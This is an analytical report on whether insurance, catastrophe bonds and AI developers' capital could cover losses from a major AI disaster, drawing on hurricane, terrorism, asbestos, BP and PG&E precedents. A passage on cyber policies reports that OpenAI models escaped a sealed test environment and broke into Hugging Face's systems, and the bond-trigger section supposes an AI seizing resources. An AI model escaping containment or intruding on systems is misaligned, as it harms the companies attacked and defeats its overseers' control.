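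Swiss Re simulated a hurricane on Andrew's path over today's property and estimated that it would cost insurers about $100 billion. That is nearly three times Andrew's inflation-adjusted loss of $35 billion, because Florida has far more property than it had in 1992.

For Katrina, by contrast, Swiss Re's simulation gives a loss close to $100 billion in 2024 prices, slightly less than the $105 billion from adjusting for inflation. The main reason is that federal and state governments spent $14.6 billion on new levees, gates, pumps and floodwalls around New Orleans. Louisiana also adopted its first statewide building codes, and the city has fewer people and less economic activity than before the storm. Higher housing and vehicle costs offset part of this reduction. In the formula, *E*, *V* and *I* together multiply Katrina's loss by about 0.95 and Andrew's by nearly 3.

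Andrew is the more typical case. Insured losses from weather have grown by about 6 percent a year on top of inflation since 1970, and Swiss Re Institute attributes more than 80 percent of that growth to rising exposure, the value of insured property at risk. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Claims Journal, 2025) quotes Karen Clark, a pioneer of catastrophe modeling, on houses with "three-car garages and five marble bathrooms." It also quotes a Swiss Re warning that some early 20th-century hurricanes would cost insurers well over $100 billion today. Katrina holds the record partly because those storms struck when there was much less to insure, so its loss is a poor guide to the worst case, even for hurricanes.

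### The costliest year

Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria cost insurers $92 billion in 2017, according to PreventionWeb. Swiss Re's first estimate for all natural catastrophes that year was $131.01 billion. S&P Global reported that the figures were $131.00 billion for 2011, when a great earthquake struck Japan, and $129.73 billion for 2005. These figures appear to be adjusted for inflation, which would make 2017 the record year by a very small margin.

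Swiss Re later put the 2017 total at $173 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Hurricane Ian sees global insurance sector suffer more than $100bn loss*. Inflation explains about 60 percent of the increase, and the rest presumably came from claims that exceeded insurers' first estimates. In 2025 prices, the total would be about $190 billion, which fits Swiss Re Institute's remark that a $400 billion year would be more than double 2017.

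2005 was probably a greater shock than 2017, compared with what was normal at the time. Losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and the other perils that Swiss Re Institute classes as "primary" were 575 percent above their trend in 2005. Total losses in 2017 were 111 percent above trend, according to Swiss Re's *sigma 1/2025* (2025).

Reinsurers usually pay more than half of the losses above the trend, and ordinary insurers pay most of the rest. If that held in 2017, reinsurers paid at least $50 billion of that year's above-trend losses in today's money. The $320 billion peak-loss scenario for 2026 would cost insurers about 1.7 times as much as 2017 did.

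### Asbestos and COVID-19

Builders once used asbestos widely as fireproofing, and workers exposed to it later sued for the harm to their health. In 2012, AM Best raised its estimate of US property and casualty insurers' eventual asbestos losses from $75 billion to $85 billion (Claims Journal, 2012). It raised the estimate again in 2016, to $100 billion, citing better treatments, earlier diagnosis and changing litigation strategies (Insurance Journal, 2016).

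The estimate has stayed at $100 billion since then. According to AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, insurers had $14.5 billion in reserve for future asbestos payments at the end of 2024 and still needed to find about $3 billion more. That implies they had already paid about $82 billion. (A larger figure in the same report, $123 billion paid to date, also includes claims for environmental pollution.)

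AM Best's data go back to 1991, and at the current rate of payment the reserves for asbestos and pollution would last until about 2032. By then, insurers would have been paying asbestos claims for more than 40 years. The $100 billion total does not seem to be adjusted for inflation, so in today's prices asbestos has probably cost more than Katrina.

Yet asbestos losses were easier to absorb in one respect, because insurers paid them slowly. In 2016, insurers were paying nearly $2.5 billion a year for asbestos, and at that rate they would need about 42 years to pay as much as Hurricane Katrina cost them. Slow payment gives insurers time to earn the money, as long as they survive and set enough aside.

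But insurers also sold the policies long before they knew what the claims would cost, and their estimates were still rising decades later. Lawsuits over AI could follow the same pattern if the harm took years to appear. An insurer could then owe far more than it had charged for, with no single disaster to warn it.

The cost of COVID-19 to insurers is harder to estimate. While claims were still coming in, the Congressional Research Service expected the pandemic's financial impact to exceed that of the September 11 attacks. It called estimates of insured losses uncertain, though some were quite large. Any total also depends on which claims it counts, since a pandemic can lead to claims for deaths, interrupted business and canceled events.

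The same analysis compares how the two disasters spread. The attacks cost insurers an amount equal to about 11 percent of US insurers' capital at the time, and foreign reinsurers took on much of the loss. The damage was concentrated in a small area, so insurers could pay for it with money from unaffected customers and regions. This is much harder in a pandemic, which affects customers everywhere at once.

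### What large losses did to insurers

#### Failures after Andrew

Hurricane Andrew bankrupted about a dozen insurers. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) counts 12 and puts their unpaid claims at $400 million, while Kent, in *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made*, counts 11. PropertyCasualty360 reports nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million. These made up about 3 percent of both the 790,000 claims and the insured loss.

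State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, lost $4 billion, about a quarter of Andrew's total insured loss, and became insolvent. Its parent company, a giant car insurer, kept it in business with emergency capital. The industry as a whole could afford Andrew, but some companies bore too much of the loss, as in the example where one of three insurers bears most of the damage.

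Some insurers still fail after catastrophes, despite the industry's record capital. Natural catastrophes left 22 US insurers unable to meet their obligations normally in the five years to 2025, according to AM Best's *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study* (2026). Hurricanes in Florida and Louisiana caused 13 of these cases in 2021 and 2022.

Insurers that survived Andrew then struggled to buy reinsurance. Cover for property catastrophes "essentially evaporated worldwide", according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *A bitter sweet memory*, and Kent reports that prices tripled. High prices attracted new investors. The first new reinsurer opened in Bermuda within three months, and by the spring of 1993 eight new reinsurers had brought in $4 billion. Florida also created a public hurricane fund, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026).

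#### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, commercial insurance policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. Reinsurers bore the heaviest losses from the attacks. They had no good way to estimate the risk of another attack, so they largely stopped covering terrorism within months, and ordinary insurers then reduced their coverage too. Sellers writes in *How 9/11 rewired American insurance* that property lending nearly stopped, because banks wouldn't lend against buildings that nobody would insure.

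Private capital had solved this problem on its own after Andrew, but terrorism insurance became widely available again only after Congress created a federal backstop in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds little apparent success since then in developing a long-term private alternative. Investors could estimate what another hurricane might cost and charge for it, but terrorism is deliberate, and insurers had little data to price it. Insurers would probably be in a similar position after a first large AI disaster.

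Eleven days after the attacks, Congress also capped each airline's liability for the crashes at the insurance it already had. According to Sellers, commentators put this coverage at roughly $6 billion in total for the four aircraft. Victims could instead accept money from a federal fund if they gave up their right to sue. Governments may therefore weaken a strict liability rule after a disaster that threatens an important industry.

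Even the limits of the policies were uncertain. The World Trade Center's leaseholder had arranged cover with 24 insurers only weeks before the attacks, and they had not agreed on the final wording, which left room for dispute over whether the two aircraft strikes counted as one insured event or two. One jury decided that most of the insurers owed payment for a single event. Another found nine insurers liable for two, which nearly doubled what they had to pay. The same dispute could arise if one faulty AI model harmed thousands of people, since insurers could owe far more if the policy limit applied to each harm separately than if all the harm counted as a single event.

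#### New capital after Katrina

Katrina and the other storms of 2005 cost reinsurers in Bermuda more than $8 billion by that November. One company, Rosemont, stopped writing new business. Three catastrophe specialists lost their top-tier credit ratings even as they raised money to replace their losses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Investors Rebuilding Bermuda Capital* (2005). In InsuranceNewsNet's *Katrina Created a Banner Year for Sidecars*, a Swiss Re manager later recalled that capital was short and some companies had to sell less cover.

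The shortage ended quickly. Investors put about $18.4 billion into Bermuda after the storm, and the total capital of the reinsurers there ended up 5 percent higher, at $47.2 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2006). Investors were attracted largely because scarce capacity had pushed prices up, so policyholders helped pay for the recovery through higher premiums.

In The Royal Gazette's *Wave of new reinsurers unlikely to happen again*, founders of the reinsurers that opened in 2005 doubt that another disaster would bring a similar wave of new companies. They expect new money to arrive through sidecars and similar investments instead.

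Insurance capacity can therefore shrink just after a disaster has used it. How fast it returns depends on whether investors have money to invest and think they can price the next loss. Katrina left the world's financial markets largely intact, but a disaster that damaged those markets could hurt insurers and the investors who might replace their capital at the same time. After the first serious AI disaster, an AI developer that had to carry insurance might find no insurer willing to renew its policy, just when a second disaster seemed more likely.

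The $105 billion insured loss from Katrina is about an eighth of the $800 billion of capital that reinsurers held in mid-2026, and reinsurers paid only part of that loss. The insured losses of 2017, which were spread over many events, come to less than a quarter of that capital. Past payments don't show whether the system could absorb more than this. Insurers have never faced a single loss ten times as large as Katrina's, which would exceed reinsurers' entire capital.

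## The cover an AI developer can buy

Insurers limit how much they risk on any one customer, so an AI developer may be able to buy very little cover even when insurers hold record capital.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, another person put the figure significantly lower. The newspaper's sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million is less than 0.04 percent of reinsurers' $800 billion of capital.

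Large companies can buy much more cover for familiar risks. A single Fortune 500 company can insure its property or cargo for billions of dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Kalinich, an AI and cyber specialist at Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers don't have enough capacity for the companies that provide AI models. Capacity here means the money insurers are willing to commit to one kind of risk, which can be scarce even when money in general is plentiful.

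Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already taken a loss larger than OpenAI's reported insurance limit. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright, and a judge gave final approval the next year (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). Insurance did not cover the full settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). A $300 million policy that paid out in full would have left Anthropic to pay the other $1.2 billion.

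In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus required before it could sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

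Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But they are consistent with what Kalinich said from the insurers' side. Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other people's losses with no maximum, so no policy with a limit can fully cover them.

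### Self-insurance and captives

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance can set aside its own money. According to Dey, OpenAI has considered doing this through a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

A captive increases the money available to victims only if it buys reinsurance from outside companies. Suppose the developer from the $3 billion example, which had $800 million of capital, moves $300 million into a captive without buying reinsurance. Victims could then collect $300 million from the captive and $500 million from the developer, the same total as before. The captive may still protect victims by setting the money aside before the developer can spend it.

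The richest developers may not need a captive insurer for moderate losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. That is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

### Why limits are low when capital is high

#### Too little loss history

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims. For AI, they have few records, and the losses vary by a factor of more than a million. CSIS lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a fraud using fake video of executives that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

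The records also go out of date quickly. In 2018, attackers typically took more than two years to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. By 2026 they took about 10 hours, according to an analysis by Gallagher Re that CSIS cites. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect that past losses will poorly predict the most important future ones.

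Suppose an insurer thinks the chance of a $300 million claim is somewhere between 0.1 percent and 5 percent a year (invented figures). The annual premium needed to cover expected claims is then between $300,000 and $15 million. The insurer can charge the higher price, which may drive the customer away, or offer a lower coverage limit so that a wrong guess costs less.

#### One fault, thousands of claims

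Kalinich worries more about a single mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. To see why, suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a full-limit claim.

If the failures are independent, about 10 policyholders will claim in a typical year, costing the insurer $100 million. In a once-in-200-years bad year, about 19 will claim, costing it $190 million. But if all 1,000 policyholders depend on one AI model and a fault in it causes every failure, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the fault appears.

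| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost in a 1-in-200 year | about $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed above average cost | about $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Premiums needed if investors want 10% a year on that capital | about $109 million | about $1.09 billion |

The average cost is the same in both cases, but the shared fault requires 110 times as much capital. Customers would have to pay about ten times as much for the same limit, before adding the insurer's expenses. Insurers might have the $9.9 billion, but few customers would pay what it costs to keep that much money ready.

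Most real cases fall somewhere between these two extremes. The standard deviation of the insurer's yearly cost is

$$\sigma = L\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

where *L* is the limit, *n* is the number of policies, *p* is the chance of a claim and *ρ* is the correlation between any two policies' claims. With no correlation, the standard deviation is $31 million, or 31 percent of the average cost. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is $104 million.

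The formula also shows why an insurer cannot solve the problem by selling more policies. Increasing the number of policies from 1,000 to 10,000 would reduce the standard deviation from 31 percent of the average cost to 10 percent if the policies were independent, but only from 104 percent to 100 percent if their losses had a correlation of 0.01.

A single fault is unlikely to trigger every policy in full, because businesses use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards. But a fault that hit one policyholder in ten would still cost $1 billion, ten times the losses in an average year.

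CSIS argues that insurers can contain cyber losses more easily because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. Its example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty product disrupted many businesses, weakens this argument. Cyber insurance still grew into a market worth billions of dollars a year, so the risk of many businesses suffering losses at once doesn't by itself make a market impossible.

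Claims on the developer's own policy could also coincide with claims on other policies, because its insurer may cover hospitals, banks and law firms that use the developer's model. In a July 2026 report cited by CSIS, an AI insurance start-up and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned the risk nor charged for it. A $300 million limit for the developer could therefore be a small part of what its insurers would have to pay for one fault.

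### The criteria for insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

| Criterion | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Random losses | Insurers can't easily tell whether failures are random |
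| Maximum possible loss (worst rating) | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss (worst rating) | One incident can bring large fines and reputational damage |
| Loss frequency | Data are scarce, though they should improve |
| Information asymmetry (worst rating) | Customers know more than insurers about how they use AI |
| Adequate premiums | Smaller firms may be unable to afford the price |
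| Acceptable limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Insurance for harmful content may be unacceptable |
| Legality | The relevant laws are still changing |

*Information asymmetry* causes two problems. Customers may take less care once insured (*moral hazard*), and the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy (*adverse selection*). Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses and found signs of adverse selection. Firms that had already suffered severe AI failures wanted more insurance than other firms did.

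More than 90 percent of the respondents saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it, so the shortage is mainly due to limited supply. However, premiums 10 percent higher would not come close to covering the tenfold increase in the 1,000-policy example.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They also assessed the ordinary business risks of generative AI, which are much milder than a catastrophe at a leading developer. Audits and shared incident records could improve the ratings for average loss and information asymmetry, but they would do less to reduce the maximum possible loss, which depends on how many people and businesses rely on the same system.

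### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers have excluded AI from their ordinary policies. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, The Information reported. The organization that drafts standard American policy wording also introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, effective January 2026.

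Some of the new exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. But insurers may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no plans to apply it.

Jia and colleagues reproduce an analysis, adapted from Aon, of how eight common types of business insurance treat 14 AI-related risks. It marks 83 of the 112 combinations as excluded unless the customer buys a special addition, though CSIS counts 90. None of the eight normally covers market manipulation or autonomous weapons. Three provide limited cover for bodily injury.

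Exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they can also hurt the victims of a developer's mistake. Someone harmed by a hospital's AI system might normally collect from the hospital's insurer. If the hospital's policy excludes AI, more of the loss falls on the developer or the victim.

Old policies can also fail to cover damage by AI even if they don't explicitly exclude it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, a group of security experts advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the policy might not pay for damage by a rogue AI agent.

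But insurers may find some exclusions hard to enforce. EconoFact points out that often neither the victim of a cyberattack nor the insurer can prove whether the attacker used AI. Many cyber and liability policies still cover AI losses, so insurers may pay for some they never meant to cover.

### Specialist AI policies

A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer in 2026. Armilla AI, which sells cover backed by members of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, offers up to $25 million for problems such as inaccurate output, and Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. A developer would need 30 of the $50 million policies to cover a loss the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

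These insurers try to reduce the information problem by examining one system closely. Munich Re, for example, agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system performs worse. This works for an AI tool with a measurable task, such as screening mortgage applications. It is much harder for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways nobody can list beforehand.

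Limits may rise as insurers gain experience. Cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and low limits in the late 1990s, and took about 20 years to become a standard product. Jia and colleagues cite a forecast from the consulting firm Deloitte that the worldwide AI insurance market could reach $4.7 billion by 2032. Even if insurers collected that much in premiums every year, they would need more than two years' premiums to pay for the $10 billion fault in the example.

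### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Developers could also seek money from investors outside the insurance industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer would arrange the bond in place of an insurer and pay investors a yearly fee, known as a coupon.

The coupon would also depend on safety. Independent assessors would score each developer on a common index, and developers with weaker safety practices would pay a higher coupon. A developer would then have a financial reason to become safer even if no disaster happened. Regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

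#### Size and price

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want compensation well above that for such an uncertain risk. They add four to six times the expected loss:

$$\text{coupon} = 2\% + (4\text{ to }6) \times 2\% = 10\%\text{ to }14\%$$

Reti and Weil think five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year for insurance. At premiums of 10 to 14 percent of the cover, the combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They regard this as a minimum and suggest that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

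Developers would pay five to seven times their expected losses, whereas Cummins and his colleagues found an average of about 1.65 times for reinsurance. At the bonds' rates, $3 billion to $5 billion of cover would cost $300 million to $700 million a year. Large developers could afford that, but they might prefer to bear the risk themselves unless a regulator required the bonds.

The 2 percent figure is a guess, because investors have no more loss history than insurers do. Reti and Weil argue that weak demand for the bonds would be useful information, since it might mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But it might only mean that investors don't know how to estimate the risk.

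#### Triggers and other weaknesses

Each bond would need a *trigger*, the condition that releases the money. Reti and Weil consider three kinds:

- **A court award.** This would identify the responsible developer fairly accurately, but victims could wait years for payment.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This would pay quickly, but might not match the actual harm.
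- **Total AI losses across the industry.** This would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would secure the money early, although victims would still have to wait for the court.

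Defining the trigger may be the hardest part. One commenter on the proposal asked what it means for an AI to control resources that legally belong to a person who does what the AI wants. The commenter also asked who would be responsible if systems from several developers acted together, or if a person used AI to obtain a biological weapon. Investors and victims would have strong reasons to dispute every such case.

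AI bonds would also be less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds, which rarely lose money because of a stock-market crash. A major AI disaster would probably push down the shares of AI companies, so many investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. This would cost money and work only if whoever took the other side of the bet could still pay after the disaster.

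Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave none of the courts, measurements or industry needed to settle a claim. The objection is weaker for disasters like Reti and Weil's example, a cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. Courts and investors would probably survive that, but the losses could be many times larger than a $500 million bond.

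## What an AI company's market value could pay

When damages exceed an AI developer's insurance, victims have to collect the rest from the developer. Some developers look rich enough to cover very large losses. The five companies in this table had a combined market value of about $12 trillion in November 2026, roughly 15 times the capital of the world's reinsurers.

| Company | Market value | AI models |
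|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | Its own, and a stake in OpenAI |
| Alphabet | $3.3 trillion | Gemini, through Google |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | Grok, through xAI |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | Claude |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | GPT |

The stock-market values are for November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares started trading. Most come from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Alphabet's value is a Bloomberg figure reported in Коммерсантъ's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026). Bloomberg ranked Anthropic seventh among the world's most valuable companies, at $1.8 trillion. Meta was not among the six companies above it, so Meta must have been worth less than $1.8 trillion.

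OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market. Its value comes from a private sale that reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. OpenAI had cut its target valuation to that level in October while seeking up to $30 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

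### Why market value is not a fund

A company's *market capitalization* is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. That price comes from the latest trade, but the calculation applies it to every share, including the great majority that nobody is selling. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, for example, is based on a sale of less than 1 percent of the company.

Anthropic's market value depends on which shares are counted. The stock closed its first day at $97.17 a share. *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) values the company at $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares. *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) values it at $1.8 trillion, which implies about 18 billion. The larger figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that people have a right to receive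 but don't own yet, such as those from employees' stock options.

Mixing the two share counts can be misleading. On December 3 the shares reached a record $118.86, yet 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company's value at only $1.57 trillion, apparently because it left out the extra shares. With those shares included, Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion that day.

Turning a company's market value into money requires buyers for its shares. Anthropic's listing brought in $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, according to Anthropic (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so investors bought 8 percent of it. The public part of the sale was the largest in history, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Selling the other 92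 percent at the same price would take more than 11 more sales of the same size.

The shares also belong to the shareholders, who can lose what they invested but owe nothing more. If a court ordered Anthropic to pay $3 trillion and its shares became worthless, shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion in value. The victims could not collect that amount, because most of it is an estimate of profits that Anthropic has not earned yet and might never earn.

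There is still a reasonable argument for counting market value, which is what investors expect to be left for them after the company pays its staff, suppliers and lenders. A business worth $1.75 trillion after its debts could in principle meet a claim of nearly that size by issuing new shares to the victims, who would then own almost all of it. But this works only if the business is still worth that much after the disaster.

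### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the money from its listing, and shareholders who sold received the rest. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the company had about $131 billion before the listing. The two sums total about $250 billion, minus fees and whatever the company has spent since. This is probably the best estimate of what Anthropic could pay quickly, and it is about a seventh of the company's market value on the first day of trading.

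Anthropic has other plans for the money. Fortune reported that the company disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a filing in early November, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to Cirrone and Chu, the $81.3 billion from the main part of the share sale covers only about a year of computing costs, and the company can't cancel many of the deals that come due later.

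Investors already allow for these commitments when they price the shares, so subtracting $895 billion from the market value would count them twice. However, cash that Anthropic spends on the commitments can't also go to victims. In bankruptcy, Anthropic could abandon the contracts, but its suppliers could then claim compensation alongside the victims.

Suppose a court awards the victims $500 billion and the company's only asset is $250 billion in cash. If the suppliers claim the full $895 billion, the victims get 36 percent of the cash, or about $90 billion. Suppliers would normally have to deduct what they could earn by renting the computers to someone else. If that reduced their claims by four-fifths, to $179 billion, the victims would get about $184 billion. But after an AI disaster, there might be few other customers for the computers, which would make the deduction smaller and bring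 the victims' payment closer to $90 billion.

The example assigns no value to Anthropic's other assets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the company rents most of its computing power, whereas OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers, so Anthropic has fewer machines for claimants to seize. Its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor, unless the disaster had shown that they were dangerous.

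A start-up's other main asset is its employees, who can leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

### How quickly the value can disappear

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, lost about 43 percent of its market value between October 6 and November 20, 2026. No disaster had damaged its factories or products, and no court had ordered it to pay anything.

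The fall began when investors grew worried about how much companies were spending on AI. By October 30 Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion, and Apple had overtaken it as the world's most valuable company, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after revelations about personal conduct. By November 20 the company's value had fallen to roughly $3 trillion.

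The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and the shares rose 31 percent that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026). The shares have since lost some of that gain. An example in *It Would Be Precisely the Wrong Person Today* (Phillips, 2026) implies a price of about $144 a share in early December, which would make the company worth roughly $3.5 trillion.

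Anthropic's share price has moved almost as sharply. It fell to $73.85 in the week after the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December 3 record was 61 percent higher. The company's fully diluted value rose from about $1.3 trillion to $2.1 trillion in less than two weeks. If a regulator accepted market value as proof that a developer could pay, its estimate of how much the developer could pay would depend heavily on the date.

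These prices also tend to move together. On the day Huang returned, an index of the 100 largest companies on the Nasdaq rose 6.8 percent by noon. If AI developers agreed to guarantee one another's debts, a disaster at one could reduce the value of all the guarantors at once.

The two start-ups may be especially exposed because investors are paying mainly for growth. EconoTimes reported third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's first-day value was about 26 times its annualized revenue (the quarterly figure multiplied by four), and OpenAI's valuation is about 31 times its own. A disaster that led governments to restrict advanced AI could remove most of the expected growth, even if existing customers stayed.

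### Companies that faced enormous claims

#### BP

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The oil company BP, which owned most of the well, was worth about $190 billion just before the explosion and about $85 billion by late June. BP had mostly insured itself, through an insurance company it owned that covered no more than $700 million.

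BP nevertheless paid for the spill. In June 2010 it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims, in installments until 2013. It stopped paying dividends for three quarters and sold about $38 billion of assets. In 2015 it agreed to pay the US government, five states and local authorities up to $18.7 billion more, over as long as 18 years. By mid-2016 BP put the total cost of the spill at $61.6 billion. Lower tax bills covered more than a quarter of that, leaving the company to pay $44 billion.

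The rest of BP's business kept making money. BP earned $16.6 billion in 2009, the year before the spill, and $25.7 billion in 2011. The spill cost it about 3.7 years of profit at the 2009 level, and it had much longer than that to pay.

#### PG&E

Power lines owned by PG&E, a California electricity and gas utility, started several deadly fires in 2017 and the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. California law can make a utility pay for fires its equipment starts even if the utility was not careless. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of more than $30 billion. Its market value had fallen from about $36 billion to less than $4 billion.

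PG&E listed $71 billion of assets and $52 billion of debts, not counting most of the fire claims. The $19 billion difference was too small to cover the claims, and most of the assets were power lines, pipes and plants that the company needed to supply its customers.

PG&E settled for $25.5 billion. Insurers that had already compensated homeowners got $11 billion, local governments got $1 billion, and a trust for the victims got $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. When the company left bankruptcy in 2020, the shares that should have provided $6.75 billion were worth little more than $4 billion. The share price later recovered, but the trust has paid only about 70 percent of the amounts it approved.

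For several years, compensation for the people whose homes PG&E had burned down depended on PG&E's share price. Victims of an AI developer might have to accept the same arrangement with a riskier company, because a developer's customers can quickly switch to a competitor, while PG&E's customers had no other electricity supplier.

#### What profits could cover

| | BP | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before | about $190 billion | about $36 billion |
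| Market value at its lowest | about $85 billion | less than $4 billion |
| Cost of the harm | $61.6 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Cost as a share of earlier market value | 32% | 71% |
| Cost in years of earlier profit | 3.7 | about 15 |

Two cases can't establish how much a company can bear, but they suggest that profits are a better guide than market value. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025. If it could bear a loss equal to as many years of profit as BP did, it could pay roughly $490 billion over time, which is only about 15 percent of its market value. This estimate assumes that Alphabet's advertising and other businesses would carry on as BP's oil fields did.

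Anthropic and OpenAI have no such profits to draw on. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's was 24 times as large, or about $14 billion, though differences in accounting make the comparison rough. Either company would have to pay from its cash or persuade investors to put in more money after the disaster.

#### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

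American coal companies must restore the land they mine and post a bond in case they don't. For decades, many states accepted *self-bonds* from large companies that passed a financial test. A self-bond is a company's own promise to pay for the clean-up, with no collateral or outside guarantor. Federal rules limited self-bonds to a quarter of the company's tangible net worth, which should have left a wide margin.

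The margin disappeared when demand for coal fell. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest producers, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Peabody had been worth nearly $20 billion five years earlier. Together, the three companies had more than $2 billion of self-bonds.

Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and $486 million of Arch's. During the bankruptcies, it settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, about 15 percent of the bonded amount in each case. For months, the state had little protection against the event the bonds were meant to cover. The public was lucky that the companies or their successors replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy.

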